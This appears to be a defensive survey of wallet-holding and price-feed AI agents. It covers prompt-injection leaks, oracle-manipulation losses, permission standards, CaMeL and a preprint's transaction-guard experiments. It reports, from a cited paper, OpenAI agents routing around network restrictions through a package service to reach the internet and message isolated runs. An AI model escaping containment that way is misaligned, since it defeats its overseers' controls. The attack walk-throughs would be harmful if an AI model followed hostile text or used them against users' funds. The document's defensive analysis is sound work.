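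*AgentCrypt* (2025) describes how hostile text can make an AI assistant leak private information on the code-hosting service GitHub. A developer asks the assistant to review the issues filed on a public project. One issue contains hostile text that leads the assistant to read the developer's private projects and publish the projects' names in a public request to change the code. The attack works because the assistant can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send information out.

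An agent can also leak information through its wallet, since some transactions can carry text and every payment reveals its amount and recipient. Even a payment within the agent's limits can disclose a secret. *AgentCrypt* gives the example of a user who may see Alice's salary but not Charlie's, and who asks for Alice's salary only if Charlie earns more than $100,000. The answer reveals whether Charlie earns more than that without showing his record. Similarly, an agent that pays a supplier one dollar only if a confidential balance exceeds some figure reveals to everyone whether the balance exceeds it.

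Nobody can remove data from a blockchain, so any disclosure there is permanent. This is more harmful for data such as medical histories, which cannot be replaced the way an exposed password can. Encrypting records before they go on the chain protects them only while the decryption key stays secret. If an agent later reveals that key, anyone can read the records already on the chain.

### A worked example: the false price

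An agent that writes data can cause losses in accounts it has no connection with. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) lists prototypes in which language models already extract facts from sources such as news and company filings and commit them to a blockchain. Controlling a price feed may require only one key. *Taking undercollateralized loans for fun and for profit*, by the security researcher samczsun, describes a simple kind of feed that accepts prices from an account the project controls. That account typically has a single key because the prices have to change quickly.

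In a hypothetical example, a lending market lets people borrow up to 75 per cent of the value of their collateral. A borrower deposits 100,000 tokens worth $1 each, which would normally support a loan of $75,000. An agent with write access to the market's price feed reads a forged announcement and reports the token's price as $4.

1. The market multiplies 100,000 tokens by $4 and values the collateral at $400,000.
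2. It lends the borrower 75 per cent of that, or $300,000.
3. The borrower keeps the money and abandons the tokens.
4. The lenders sell the tokens for $100,000 and are $200,000 short.

The attacker needed no treasury key, and the agent made no payment. The lenders' money moved because the market's code trusted the feed. In general, if a market lends a share *r* of the reported value, and the feed reports a price *p′* for *q* tokens whose true price is *p*, the lenders' shortfall is

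*q*(*rp′* − *p*),

whenever this is positive. With *r* at 75 per cent, the lenders lose money once the reported price is more than 1/0.75, or about 1.33, times the true price. Below that, the collateral still covers the loan. The formula assumes that the tokens sell at their true price and that the market has enough money to lend.

A larger version of this happened in July 2026 at Bonzo Lend, a lending market on the Hedera blockchain. The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026) reports that an attacker deposited tokens worth a few dollars and got a price accepted that was about a trillion times too high. Within seconds, the attacker had borrowed about $9.05 million. The false price stayed in place for 45 minutes. The fault was in an outside company's software for verifying price updates, and no AI agent was involved, but the market would have behaved the same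 way if an authorised agent had sent that price.

Pricing collateral too low hurts borrowers first, because lending markets let anyone repay part of a borrower's debt in return for collateral when that collateral no longer appears to cover the loan. In February 2026, the lending service Moonwell priced cbETH, a token worth about $2,200, at $1.12. According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, others seized 1,096 cbETH from borrowers, and $1.78 million of debt remained unpaid. An AI model had helped write the faulty code, so the OECD's incident monitor lists the case as *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026). But nobody had misled the model, and it was not running the price feed.

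Most earlier attackers had no write access and instead manipulated market prices. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (2020) describes one who traded a dollar-pegged token to raise its price to about two and a half times its value on the exchanges that a lending platform used for its prices. The attacker then borrowed against the token and made about $635,000 at the lenders' expense. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) puts the losses from 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022 at over $400 million.

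That total is a poor guide to the present. *Flash loan attackers shift to logic exploits, study finds* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that attackers who use flash loans, which a borrower must repay within the same transaction, have moved from manipulating prices to exploiting flaws in a service's logic. These flaws now account for 55 per cent of flash-loan losses. An agent with write access would make price manipulation cheap again, because the attacker would not have to spend money moving a market.

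### Reporters, delays and price bounds

Suppose the market in the illustration took prices from five reporters and used their median, the middle value. If one or two of them reported $4 and the rest reported $1, the median would still be $1 and the lenders would lose nothing. An average would protect the lenders less well, because one false report of $4 would raise it to $1.60. The borrower could then take $120,000, leaving the lenders $20,000 short.

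The median helps only if the reporters fail independently. Five agents that use the same model and read the same forged announcement may all report $4. OpenZeppelin, a security company, recommends verifiers under separate control in its review of a theft from the crypto project KelpDAO. The attacker forged a message by compromising the data source of a single verifier, and OpenZeppelin concludes that requiring two independent verifiers to agree would have made the attack ineffective. Under such a rule, however, one faulty reporter can block every update.

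A delay gives people time to notice a false price before anyone can borrow against it. In November 2025, a price feed used by Moonwell hugely overvalued a token, and an attacker exploited the error within 30 seconds, according to Web3 Is Going Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*. Clawditor's *BonqDAO* (2023), a review of an earlier attack, suggests using the previous price report until a dispute period has passed. But delays also slow repairs. When Moonwell mispriced cbETH three months later, its monitoring caught the error and its staff restricted new loans, but correcting the feed required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days, and the seizures of collateral continued. A delay on new prices therefore works best when somebody can suspend loans and seizures immediately.

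Many markets use an average price over time, which has a similar effect. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) cites research showing that the protection such an average gives depends on how much it costs to push the market price away from its true level. An agent that writes the price directly avoids that cost, so an average only delays the damage. In the illustration, a one-hour average would pass the safe level of $1.33 after the agent reported $4 for 6 minutes and 40 seconds. At Bonzo Lend, the false price was so high that it would have pushed an ordinary hourly average past a safe level almost at once.

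A limit on price changes would have stopped that update. QuillAudits' *Bonzo Finance $9.05M Oracle Verifier Zero-Signature Exploit (Explained)* (2026) recommends rejecting or flagging any price that changes by more than a set threshold, and adding a second price source for tokens that have only one. Clawditor gives a limit of 10 per cent an hour as an example. If the market in the illustration applied that limit, three hourly false updates would raise the price to $1.331, and the collateral would still just cover the loan. A fourth would raise the price to about $1.46 and leave the lenders about $9,800 short. The agent would have to send false prices for 15 hours to reach $4.

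The same bound does harm when a price really collapses. If the token fell from $1 to $0.50, the feed could report no less than $0.90 in the first hour, and the market would lend $67,500 against tokens worth $50,000. The market can avoid this by suspending new loans whenever a price hits the bound, although borrowers then have to wait.

Bounds also work only for quantities that normally change gradually. A prediction market, where people bet on events, needs a feed to report outcomes such as who won an election, and a false answer is no further from the previous value than a true one. These markets have to rely on independent reporters and time for disputes instead. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* favours combining automated answers with human oversight for such markets.

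## Limiting what the agent is allowed to do

Under capability scoping, the operator grants an agent only the actions, amounts, recipients and time that its task needs, which leaves an attacker less to misuse. These limits apply before the agent acts, whereas medians, delays and price bounds reduce the damage after a misled agent has written something false. Capability scoping comes from operating-systems research of the 1960s and 1970s. The blockchain standards that now apply it to agents use its terms, sometimes with a different meaning.

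### Joining a name to a right

The term "capability" goes back to 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn's *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* described a system in which every running program has a list of capabilities. Levy's *Capability-Based Computer Systems* (1984) defines a capability as a data structure containing a unique identifier for an object, such as a file or a printer, and the access rights that state what the holder may do with it. To use a file, a program points to an entry in its list that identifies the file and shows whether the program may read or write it. The program cannot ask for any file it likes by name. The operating system or the hardware stops programs from altering these entries, because a program that could edit a capability could give itself access to anything.

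The holder of a capability can make a version with fewer rights and pass that on. If the original is (*o*, *R*), where *o* is the object and *R* the set of rights, the new one is (*o*, *R′*) with *R′* ⊆ *R*. For example, a program that is allowed to read and write a file can give another program permission only to read it. The second program cannot add the right to write, so authority cannot grow as it passes from one holder to the next.

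Spending rights complicate this rule because they get used up. Suppose an agent that may spend $10,000 a day passes the same right to each of two subordinate agents. Neither copy exceeds the original, but together the two agents could spend $20,000 a day. The total stays at $10,000 only if spending under all the copies counts toward one shared limit.

Miller and colleagues explain why capabilities would have stopped the compiler, the original confused deputy, from overwriting Tymshare's billing file. The customer chose the output file, while Tymshare supplied the authority to write to it. A program that combines one party's choice with another party's authority can easily give the first party something it has no right to. In a capability system, the customer must hand over a capability for the output file. He has none for the billing file, so he cannot name it as the destination.

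An agent that pays invoices has the same problem as the compiler, because the invoice names the recipient but the company's key authorizes the payment. The company could instead give the agent permission only to pay 400 USDC to the designer's address. The agent then couldn't pay a forged invoice that lists a different address.

This protection does not stop the agent from misusing permissions it properly holds, so a forged invoice in an approved supplier's name can still succeed. Miller and colleagues claim only that capabilities make it possible to write a program that keeps its authorities separate, and the program must still track what each one is for. An ordinary program has that purpose written into its code, but a language model infers it from text that an attacker may have supplied. Whoever grants the permissions can also be deceived. If a clerk copies a new supplier's address from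 a forged invoice, the agent gets a valid permission to pay the forger.

### Limits that an account can enforce

Smart-contract accounts under ERC-4337 can apply these ideas through session keys. The details differ between products, but the process is roughly this:

1. The owner registers the agent's key with the account, along with limits such as one exchange contract, one function and an expiry date.
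2. The agent signs a request with its own key, and the account's validation function compares the request with the limits for that key.
3. The function also returns the period in which the key is valid, and the entry contract rejects requests outside it.
4. If the request passes, the account carries it out as though the owner had ordered it.

The services that forward these requests restrict what validation code may read, so a rule that depends on a market price usually has to run during the trade itself. *EIP-7702 Explained*, published by Eco, a company that sells stablecoin services, dates ERC-4337's launch on the main network to March 2023. The standard does not define session keys, so two accounts that offer them may limit different things.

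Eco also points out that ERC-4337 required users to open a new account and move their funds. EIP-7702 lets them keep the old one. It took effect on Ethereum on 7 May 2025, according to Pimlico's *EIP-7702*. The owner of an ordinary account signs an authorisation that names a contract, and the chain stores a pointer to it on the account. A transaction sent to the account then runs the contract's code. OpenZeppelin's *EOA Delegation* lists keys with limited permissions among the uses. The pointer stays until someone signs a replacement with the account's key, although Eco calls the arrangement temporary.

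Under EIP-7702, the original private key keeps its full power and can replace the account's code, so even strict code cannot limit an agent that holds this key. A newer Ethereum proposal would let an account disable its original key irreversibly. This would prevent an agent from using the key to bypass the code, but the owner could no longer fall back on the key if the code were faulty.

In *ERC-7710* (McPeck, Finlay and colleagues, 2024), "delegation" means that an account grants authority to somebody else, whereas in EIP-7702 it means that an account hands its behaviour to a piece of code. *ERC-7710* proposes a standard way to use granted authority. The agent asks a contract called the delegation manager for an action and sends proof of its authority, usually a message signed by the owner. The manager checks the proof and, if it is valid, calls the owner's account, which performs the action.

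In MetaMask's version, the limits are separate contracts called caveat enforcers, each of which checks one condition. A delegation without any has "infinite and unbounded authority", according to MetaMask's *Caveat enforcers*, so a developer who forgets to add them grants unlimited authority. MetaMask says an agent can pass on a subset of the authority it received, which is consistent with capability theory. But ERC-7710 leaves the format of permissions to each manager, so this limit is reliable only if the manager enforces it. MetaMask also allows open delegations, which any account can use, so an agent that reveals one gives the permission to everyone who reads it.

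ERC-7710 does not cover how an agent gets a delegation. *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) proposed a standard request for this. An application tells the wallet which account will use the permission, the type and amount requested, and which rules should apply, such as an expiry date. The wallet shows the user the request and, if they approve it, returns the data the application needs to use the permission through ERC-7710.

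Isailovic and colleagues let the wallet "attenuate" a requested permission, which they explain as "reduce or increase", although in capability theory attenuation can only reduce a permission. Their sample response grants an allowance 65,536 times as large as the one in the sample request and omits the expiry date. This is probably a careless illustration of the format, but it is a good reason for an operator to check what the wallet granted as well as what the application requested.

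ERC-7710 was still marked as a draft at the end of April 2026, and an August copy of Eco's *ERC-7715 Session Keys 2026* also lists ERC-7715 as a draft, so both texts can still change. The earlier draft of ERC-7710 describes the manager as a single shared contract, while a revised text, Ethereum's *ERC-7710*, allows several managers and adds AI agents to the list of intended users. Wallets have added support before the standards are final. Eco reports that Coinbase's smart wallet introduced permissions based on ERC-7715 in 2024. According to MetaMask's *ERC-7715 permissions*, MetaMask's support at first required Flask, its build for developers.

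Treasuries in Safe accounts can limit an agent with modules. An allowance module sets how much of each token a delegate may spend, and can renew that amount at set intervals. A role module, such as Zodiac Roles, stores the contracts, functions and values that holders of a role may use. Organisations already use both kinds, and neither depends on the draft standards. A module can execute transactions without the usual number of signatures. This is convenient for an agent but dangerous if the module's code is wrong, as when a faulty module let an attacker empty 88 Safe accounts.

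### Contract, server or prompt

A limit of $10,000 a day can be a rule in a contract, a setting on a wallet provider's server or a sentence in the agent's instructions. These offer very different levels of protection.

| Where the limit is | What an attacker has to overcome | What the limit can take into account | How the operator changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A flaw in the code, or control of a key that can change the rules | Amounts, addresses, functions and other facts on the chain | By a transaction, which may need several signatures |
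| Provider's server | The server, a login that can change its settings, or any way to sign without it | Facts on the chain, plus the provider's own records, such as logins and past requests | In the provider's settings, usually at once |
| Prompt | The model's judgement | Anything a person can put into words | By editing the text |

A limit in the prompt still helps prevent honest mistakes, and it can state preferences that no smart contract could check, such as favoring established companies. But it depends on the model to follow it, and hostile text can mislead the model.

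An operator can check what enforces a $10,000 limit by sending the wallet software a tool call for $10,001 on a test network, without involving the model. If the payment goes through, only the prompt was enforcing the limit. If it fails, the operator can sign the same payment with the agent's key and submit it to the chain without going through the provider. The payment will fail again if a contract enforces the limit, but will go through if only the provider's server does.

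A product's support for ERC-7715 does not guarantee that an agent's limits will be enforced. Isailovic and colleagues specify how an application and a wallet exchange a permission request but leave enforcement to the wallet, and they acknowledge that users must trust the wallet's software to do it correctly.

### A trading policy: $300,000 or $9,000

Suppose a company lets its agent swap tokens on one exchange, up to $10,000 a day for 30 days. If a contract limits only the exchange and the daily amount, a misled agent can lose $300,000 over the 30 days.

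Naming the exchange does not lower this figure. On many exchanges, whoever orders a swap also chooses the address that receives the purchased tokens, so the agent could spend the company's dollars on tokens and send them to an attacker. It could also buy a worthless token that the attacker created and send that to the company.

Two further conditions make a large difference. The purchased tokens must go to the company's account, and they must be worth at least 97 per cent of what the company sold. Each trade can then lose at most 3 per cent, and the maximum loss falls to 0.03 × $300,000, or $9,000. With a daily cap *D*, a term of *n* days and a maximum loss *f* on each trade, as a share of the amount sold, the total loss *L* satisfies

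*L* ≤ *f* × *D* × *n*.

The cap applies to the total that the agent sells in a day, however many trades it makes. The 97 per cent rule is a post-condition, which is a requirement on the result of a transaction. If the result fails the requirement, the chain cancels the whole transaction. An attacker could still take the other 3 per cent by pushing up a token's price just before the agent buys it and selling afterwards.

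The $9,000 bound depends on several assumptions:

- The daily cap counts sales of every token. If it counts only dollars sold, the agent can keep swapping one purchased token for another. After 100 such trades at a 3 per cent loss each, less than 5 per cent of the money is left.
- The contract uses a price that the attacker cannot falsify. If the price source doubles the value of the purchased token, the company can lose 51.5 per cent of each trade, or $154,500 in total.
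- Fees count towards the 3 per cent. Otherwise, a misled agent can waste money on network fees by making thousands of tiny trades.
- Each day is a 24-hour period that starts when the permission does. If the cap resets at midnight and the permission starts at noon, the 30 days touch 31 calendar days, and the bound rises to $9,300.
- The loss is the loss at the time of the trade. If a token falls in value a week later, that is an ordinary investment loss, which the bound does not cover.
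- The contract's code is correct, and the agent has no other permission over the account.

MetaMask's documentation gives a smaller example of a similar policy, a permission to spend 10 USDC a day on ether for a month. But the standard permission types may not be enough to enforce the stricter bound. *EIP-7715 Account with Permissions*, from the wallet TokenPocket's documentation, lists four types, all of which cap an amount over time. None of them restricts spending to a particular exchange or requires anything in return, so a company that relied on them alone could lose the full $300,000.

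Two of TokenPocket's permission types are periodic allowances, which reset after each period, and two are streaming allowances, which grow every second. If the allowance is $10,000 a day, an attacker can take $10,000 just before the reset and another $10,000 just after it. A stream of $10,000 a day avoids this because it grows by only about 12 cents a second. But if the agent makes no trades for five days, the available allowance grows to $50,000 unless the permission also has a ceiling.

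### Expiry, revocation, delay and approval

An expiry date limits the damage even if nobody notices an attack. Shortening the policy from 30 days to 7 lowers the two bounds to $70,000 and $2,100 but requires weekly renewal. Expiry does not undo what the agent has already done, so if the agent granted someone a token allowance, that allowance remains after the agent's key expires. ERC-7715 also lets a wallet offer a type of permission without supporting an expiry date for it.

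Revocation ends a permission early. Redell's *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (1974) examined the conflict between letting people pass permissions on freely and withdrawing them later. Miller and colleagues describe his solution with three parties. Alice gives Bob access to Carol through a forwarder, which relays his messages and which Alice can turn off. When she does, Bob loses access to Carol, and so does anyone he passed it to.

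A delegation manager can serve the same purpose. The agent holds a signed message that anyone can copy. The owner cannot recall the copies, but they are useless once the manager refuses them. If the manager checks the whole chain of grants each time, revoking the first grant also stops everyone further down the chain.

To revoke a permission, the owner has to notice that something is wrong, send a transaction and wait for a block to include it, while the attacker may be sending transactions too. A company that revokes the permission on the third day could have lost $30,000 under the looser policy and $900 under the stricter one. Revoking can also be awkward, and Curvegrid's *A Practical Look at EIP-7702 and Wallet Delegation* (2026) calls for better support in wallets. Curvegrid, which offers a free tool for viewing EIP-7702 delegations, adds that users previously had to inspect the ledger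 by hand or write code to find them.

An honest agent must also handle permissions that end while it is working. Ethereum's revised text of ERC-7710 suggests that applications consider retrying with "escalating permission requests". This is risky for an agent that reads hostile text, because an attacker who makes its transactions fail could get it to request ever wider permissions. A safer design would stop the agent and let a person who has not read the same text decide whether to extend its permissions.

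Some permissions are narrow enough to help with defence. One of MetaMask's caveats restricts a delegate to cancelling token allowances. A monitoring agent with only this right could cancel an unlimited allowance at any hour without human involvement. If hostile text misled the agent, it could interrupt legitimate services by cancelling allowances they need, but it could not take any tokens.

Delays work better for rule changes than for trades. A contract can lower the daily cap immediately but wait two days before raising it. If an attacker tricks somebody into approving a higher cap, the company has two days to cancel the change. A two-day wait before each swap would make the agent useless, because the price would have moved by then.

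Human approval can catch mistakes that a contract cannot detect, but people get tired of giving it. An agent that makes 40 trades a day would ask for 1,200 approvals in 30 days, and a person who has approved the first thousand is unlikely to read the next one closely. Dan Finlay of MetaMask, whose forum post *ERC 7710* led to the standard, wanted to reduce this fatigue by having users choose the assets and limits themselves at the start of a session, instead of confirming many small requests. Approval is then best kept for exceptions, such as a trade above the cap or a payment to a new recipient.

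### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, three American universities and elsewhere, extends this approach to agents in general. It argues that developers should treat the model as an operating system treats an unknown program. The model may request any action, and a small trusted component, the reference monitor, permits or rejects it under a written policy. A model that resists manipulation makes the monitor's work easier, but security must not depend on that resistance.

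The paper takes its main principles from older computer security. An agent should have the least privilege its task requires, every request should go through the monitor, and nobody should be able to tamper with the monitor. The system should also control where information goes after the agent reads it, and its designers should expect people to make mistakes with permission prompts and settings.

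The paper applies these principles to eleven attacks on chat and coding assistants. One targeted the coding agent Claude Code, whose developers required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places but exempted one that looked harmless. A misled agent could use that command to leak secrets. A summary table lists a breach of least privilege in six of the attacks, and the text adds a seventh. The table lists a failure to control information flow in all eleven. By the paper's classification, narrower permissions alone would have addressed only seven of the eleven attacks. This classification is retrospective, and none of the attacks targeted a wallet, so it does not show how much theft the principles would prevent.

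Wallet agents are easier to control than most agents in one respect, because the account can check the exact function, recipient and amount of each blockchain transaction before executing it. Permitted transactions are therefore easier to list than permitted tool combinations, which the paper warns are endless. But the account can't check the agent's emails or file access, so those need separate controls.

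Writing the policy remains difficult for every kind of agent. A person might ask an agent to invest cautiously and avoid anything suspicious, but a contract needs numbers and addresses. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that existing systems often leave this translation to a language model without checking the result. Finlay's forum post also imagines a model turning a user's words into limits. If such a model reads hostile text first, the attacker can influence the limits. The paper's ideal is a translator whose formal policy provably agrees with the original wording in every situation, but it concedes that nobody can check this directly while the wording is ambiguous. For now, a person has to write or review the limits, preferably before the agent reads anything from outside.

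Another objection is that a capable enough model will find a way around any outside control. The paper discusses the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, running with some safeguards disabled, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct network connections but still let them fetch software through a shared package service. The agents used that service to reach the internet and to exchange messages between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The paper attributes this to incomplete controls and does not accept that such controls must fail. That reading is reasonable, but it means a limit protects only against the routes its designers thought of.

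### CaMeL: checking where data came from

CaMeL, a design from 2025, builds a reference monitor into the agent's own software. Before reading any outside text, a model turns the user's request into a plan written in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary software then runs the plan step by step. When a step has to interpret a web page or an invoice, a second model without access to tools reads it. The software records where each piece of data came from, and before every tool call it checks this record against a policy.

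In the example of the designer's invoice, the plan might be to read the amount from the invoice, look up the designer's address in the company's supplier list and pay. Hostile text in the invoice cannot add a step, because the plan already exists. The policy can also reject any recipient address that does not come from the supplier list, including one taken from the invoice. A wallet contract could not enforce that rule, because it receives the address but not its source. The amount does come from the invoice, however, so a false amount will pass unless the policy caps it.

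*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adapts the design for companies and compares it with sandboxing, which confines a program to certain files and connections. If a sandbox permits email, a misled agent can still send out secrets in an ordinary-looking message. CaMeL can block that message based on where its contents came from. It also leaves the model unchanged, so a company can use it with a model it cannot retrain. The paper criticises CaMeL's use of Python because some of the language's features make it hard to analyse a plan before it runs and prevent strong guarantees about where data can go.

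CaMeL suits tasks that someone can plan in advance. A trading agent that reacts to news is a harder case, because untrusted text is supposed to affect its decisions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that when a model combines several sources, current methods have to assume that its output carries all their labels. After a few steps, everything the agent produces counts as untrusted. The policy must then either block every trade or allow trades based on untrusted text. If it allows them, CaMeL can still keep the exchange and the recipient fixed, but the company also needs a loss limit like the one that gave the $9,000 bound.

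CaMeL's checks also run on the operator's computers, so a thief who has the key can avoid them. Limits in a smart contract would still apply to the thief, so it is worth having both.

### Do tight limits defeat the purpose?

People use agents because they can pursue a loosely described goal without asking at every step. Critics can fairly question how much autonomy an agent keeps if it may act only in ways somebody listed beforehand. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* partly agrees, acknowledging that controls outside the model take engineering work, can slow an agent down and may stop it from completing legitimate tasks.

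The company can estimate whether the trading policy's limits are worth their cost. Suppose that using only one exchange and refusing some trades costs the company 0.2 per cent of the $300,000 it trades, or $600. The limits reduce its maximum loss by $291,000. If a successful attack would take the maximum with or without the limits, they pay for themselves once the chance of a successful attack during the 30 days exceeds 600/291,000, or about 0.2 per cent. A single attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 5 at roughly that rate in Anthropic's tests, and a real attacker can try more than once.

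A list of permitted contracts works poorly for an agent whose job is to find opportunities that nobody has thought of. Its owner cannot list the right contracts in advance, and a short list would remove most of the agent's value. The owner can still limit the agent's balance. An agent with $5,000 in its wallet and no other restrictions can lose at most $5,000, provided that nothing refills the wallet automatically and the agent has no permissions over other accounts.

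## Checking each transaction before and during execution

Some agents need permissions too broad to rule out every harmful choice. Operators can still check each transaction these agents propose, and there are four common ways to do so. Suppose an agent wants to swap $10,000 in USDC for ether.

The simplest check is a fixed list of permitted contracts, functions and recipients. It takes almost no time and hostile text has no effect on it, but it allows a swap on an approved exchange at any price. A simulation runs the transaction on a copy of the chain's current state and shows what the account would gain and lose, such as $6,000 worth of ether for a payment of $10,000. A second language model can check whether the decoded transaction matches the task. These three checks run before the wallet signs. A post-condition is enforced during execution. For example, the account can cancel the swap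 unless it receives at least $9,700 worth of ether.

### Right when made, wrong when executed

A check before signing uses the state of the chain at that moment, but other people may change something the transaction depends on before it executes. Vumetric's *New Web3 attack exploits transaction simulations to steal crypto* (2025) lists a theft of this kind, reported in January 2025. According to Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing*, a fraudulent website offered the victim a payment, and the wallet's simulation showed a tiny amount of ether arriving. The site's operators then changed the state of the contract behind the offer. About 30 seconds later the victim signed, and the transaction took 143.45 ether, worth about $460,000. The victim was a person, but an agent that relied on the same preview would have signed too.

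Scam Sniffer, which makes a browser security extension, recommends that wallets refresh their simulations more often and show each simulation's age. This shortens the delay between simulation and execution but cannot eliminate it, because a signed transaction still has to wait to be included in a block.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. For example, an agent may check a file and then act on it after somebody has altered it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of the problem in agents based on language models. It introduces a benchmark of 66 tasks and reports that three countermeasures together cut the rate of such flaws only from 12 to 8 per cent. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, lists only two papers on the problem.

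Blockchains make the problem worse because anyone can see a waiting transaction and act before it executes. Another trader can move the price. An exchange contract's administrator may be able to replace its code, and the owner of a token's contract may be able to raise the token's transfer fee.

Hu, He and Wang (2025), in *WalletProbe*, tested 39 popular browser-based wallets and security checkers. Ten offered transaction simulations, and all ten could show a result that differed from the real one because another transaction in the same block might execute first. The researchers call this an inherent limitation. In two of the ten, MetaMask and Rabby, a hostile contract could also appear harmless in the simulation and then cause harm on the chain. Both wallets responded by hiding previews for such transactions.

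A simulation may even start from false data about the chain. Wallets usually take this data from an outside provider without verifying it, according to *Trust minimized transaction simulation using state proofs*.

### How Proof-Gated Signing works

*Proof-Gated Signing*, a September 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Bravish Ghosh, combines a simulation with post-conditions. A program called the guard controls the signing key, so the agent can only propose transactions. The guard handles each proposal in five steps:

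1. It runs the transaction on a local copy of the chain and records the effects on balances, token allowances, contract ownership and payments.
2. It refuses if the transaction fails or breaks one of four fixed rules. Money sent to ordinary addresses must go to approved payees, within a cap for each. No untrusted spender may keep an allowance afterwards. Contracts that the account owns must keep their owner, and tokens without a known price may not move in or out.
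3. It checks that the loss stays within the policy at every price in a band around the stated price. In the experiments, the band was 0.5 per cent either side.
4. It sets minimum results for the real execution. The account may pay out no more than in the simulation and must receive at least 99 per cent of what it received there. The guard then tries to prove that every outcome that meets these minimums satisfies the policy. If the proof fails, it tries again with 100 per cent, and refuses if that fails too.
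5. It signs a call that contains both the transaction and the post-conditions. The account notes its balances, executes the transaction, compares the results with the conditions and cancels everything if one of them fails.

Step 5 closes the gap because the trade and the comparison happen in a single transaction, so nobody can insert a change between them. A result better than the minimum can never break the policy, because each extra dollar the account keeps lowers its loss by a dollar but lowers the permitted loss by at most three cents.

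The guard does the proof with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. It looks for a price and an outcome that meet the minimums but break the policy. If none exist, the policy holds. If the solver finds some, the guard returns them to the agent as the reason for refusal, for instance a loss of $3,458 with ether at $2,487.50 and USDC at $1.005. Ghosh concedes that the present policy doesn't need a solver, since the worst case always lies at the extremes of the permitted ranges and a short calculation would find it. He included one so that the guard can handle more complicated policies later.

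### The loss limit and the session budget

Let *V* be the value that leaves the account in a transaction and *L* the part of it that nothing coming in makes up for. Neither figure includes money that approved payees receive. The policy requires

*L* ≤ *sV* + *f* and *W* + *L* ≤ *W*<sub>max</sub>,

where *W* is the loss so far in the session. In the experiments *s* was 3 per cent, *f* was $25 and the session budget *W*<sub>max</sub> was $5,000.

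Suppose the agent swaps $10,000 in USDC for ether worth $9,800. The permitted loss is $325, so the guard allows the swap, which loses $200. After 25 such swaps the losses total $5,000, and the guard refuses the 26th.

That calculation leaves out the price band. If USDC is worth 0.5 per cent more than stated and ether 0.5 per cent less, the swap loses $299 against a limit of $326.50. The swap still passes, but the guard has to leave room in the budget for that worst case. If the guard records earlier losses at the stated prices, it will reject the 25th swap.

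The band also leaves no tolerance for adverse price movement. If the account accepted 1 per cent less ether than in the simulation, the worst-case loss would be about $397, so the guard requires the full simulated amount. Any adverse price movement before execution then cancels the swap. For a $10,000 trade, this happens whenever the simulated cost exceeds about 1.3 per cent.

### Results in 260 scenarios

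Ghosh tested the guard on a simulated blockchain with a wallet that held about $1.85 million. He wrote 14 kinds of attack and 12 kinds of legitimate task, and ran each in ten versions with random amounts. Scripts proposed the harmful transactions as though hostile text had already misled the agent, so the test measures the guard, not the model. A scenario counted as harmful if, without any defence, it sent more than $1 to an attacker or to an address from which nobody can recover it, or changed a vault's owner. This definition does not depend on the guard's policy.

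| Check | Attacks prevented, of 140 | Legitimate tasks completed, of 120 | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120 (100%) | $12.18 million |
| Fixed list | 100 (71.4%) | 100 (83.3%) | $558,000 |
| Simulation with the loss rules, no post-conditions | 81 (57.9%) | 117 (97.5%) | $855,000 |
| Full system without checks on what payees receive | 121 (86.4%) | 117 (97.5%) | $80,000 |
| Full system | 131 (93.6%) | 117 (97.5%) | $42,000 |

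The fixed list did better than these totals suggest. In 50 of the attacks, somebody changed the state of the chain between the check and the execution. The list stopped all of the other 90, while the full system stopped 81. Ghosh says this is because most of his attacks used contracts that weren't on the list. The list also blocked 20 legitimate trades, 10 of them because they used an honest exchange that wasn't on it.

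Based on the published results, an operator who ran the list and the full system together would have stopped all 140 attacks and completed 100 of the 120 legitimate tasks, but Ghosh did not test this combination.

Ghosh gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 88 to 97 per cent for the share of attacks the full system prevents. That range treats the 140 scenarios as independent, but they are ten versions each of 14 kinds of attack, and versions of the same kind nearly always had the same outcome. The full system prevented all ten versions of 13 kinds and only one version of the other. The overall rate therefore depends mostly on which kinds of attack Ghosh included, and he warns against reading it as an estimate of real-world effectiveness.

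### The 50 cases of changed state

Simulation without post-conditions missed all 50 of these attacks, and the fixed list missed 40. The list stopped the other ten only because it did not include the contract whose code changed. With the full system, no attacker gained anything. The account cancelled 40 of the transactions, and the other ten executed without harm.

The cancelled transactions included ten payments in a token whose owner raised the transfer fee after the check. The account's balance fell by the same amount as in the simulation, but the payee would have received only 10 to 70 per cent of the money. Only a condition on the payee's balance detects this. Ghosh's first draft counted the intended payment instead of the amount received, an error found by an independent audit whose author he does not name.

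In the ten transactions that executed, the attacker could read the post-conditions while each transaction waited and trade ahead of it within the limits those conditions set. The same attacker took between $13,300 and $32,300 each time without a guard, but could not profit with one, because the tolerance was only 1 per cent and the attacker paid a 0.3 per cent fee on both buying and selling. Ghosh cautions that this depends on the size of the trades and of the market. In general, such an attacker can take up to roughly the tolerance, which is about $1,000 on a $100,000 swap.

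Many exchanges let a trader set a minimum amount to receive, and a correct minimum would have stopped some of these attacks. But the agent sets that minimum, and in several scenarios the misled agent set it to zero. A minimum on one swap also doesn't prevent a new allowance, a change of ownership or a second transfer hidden in the same batch.

### Small losses that add up

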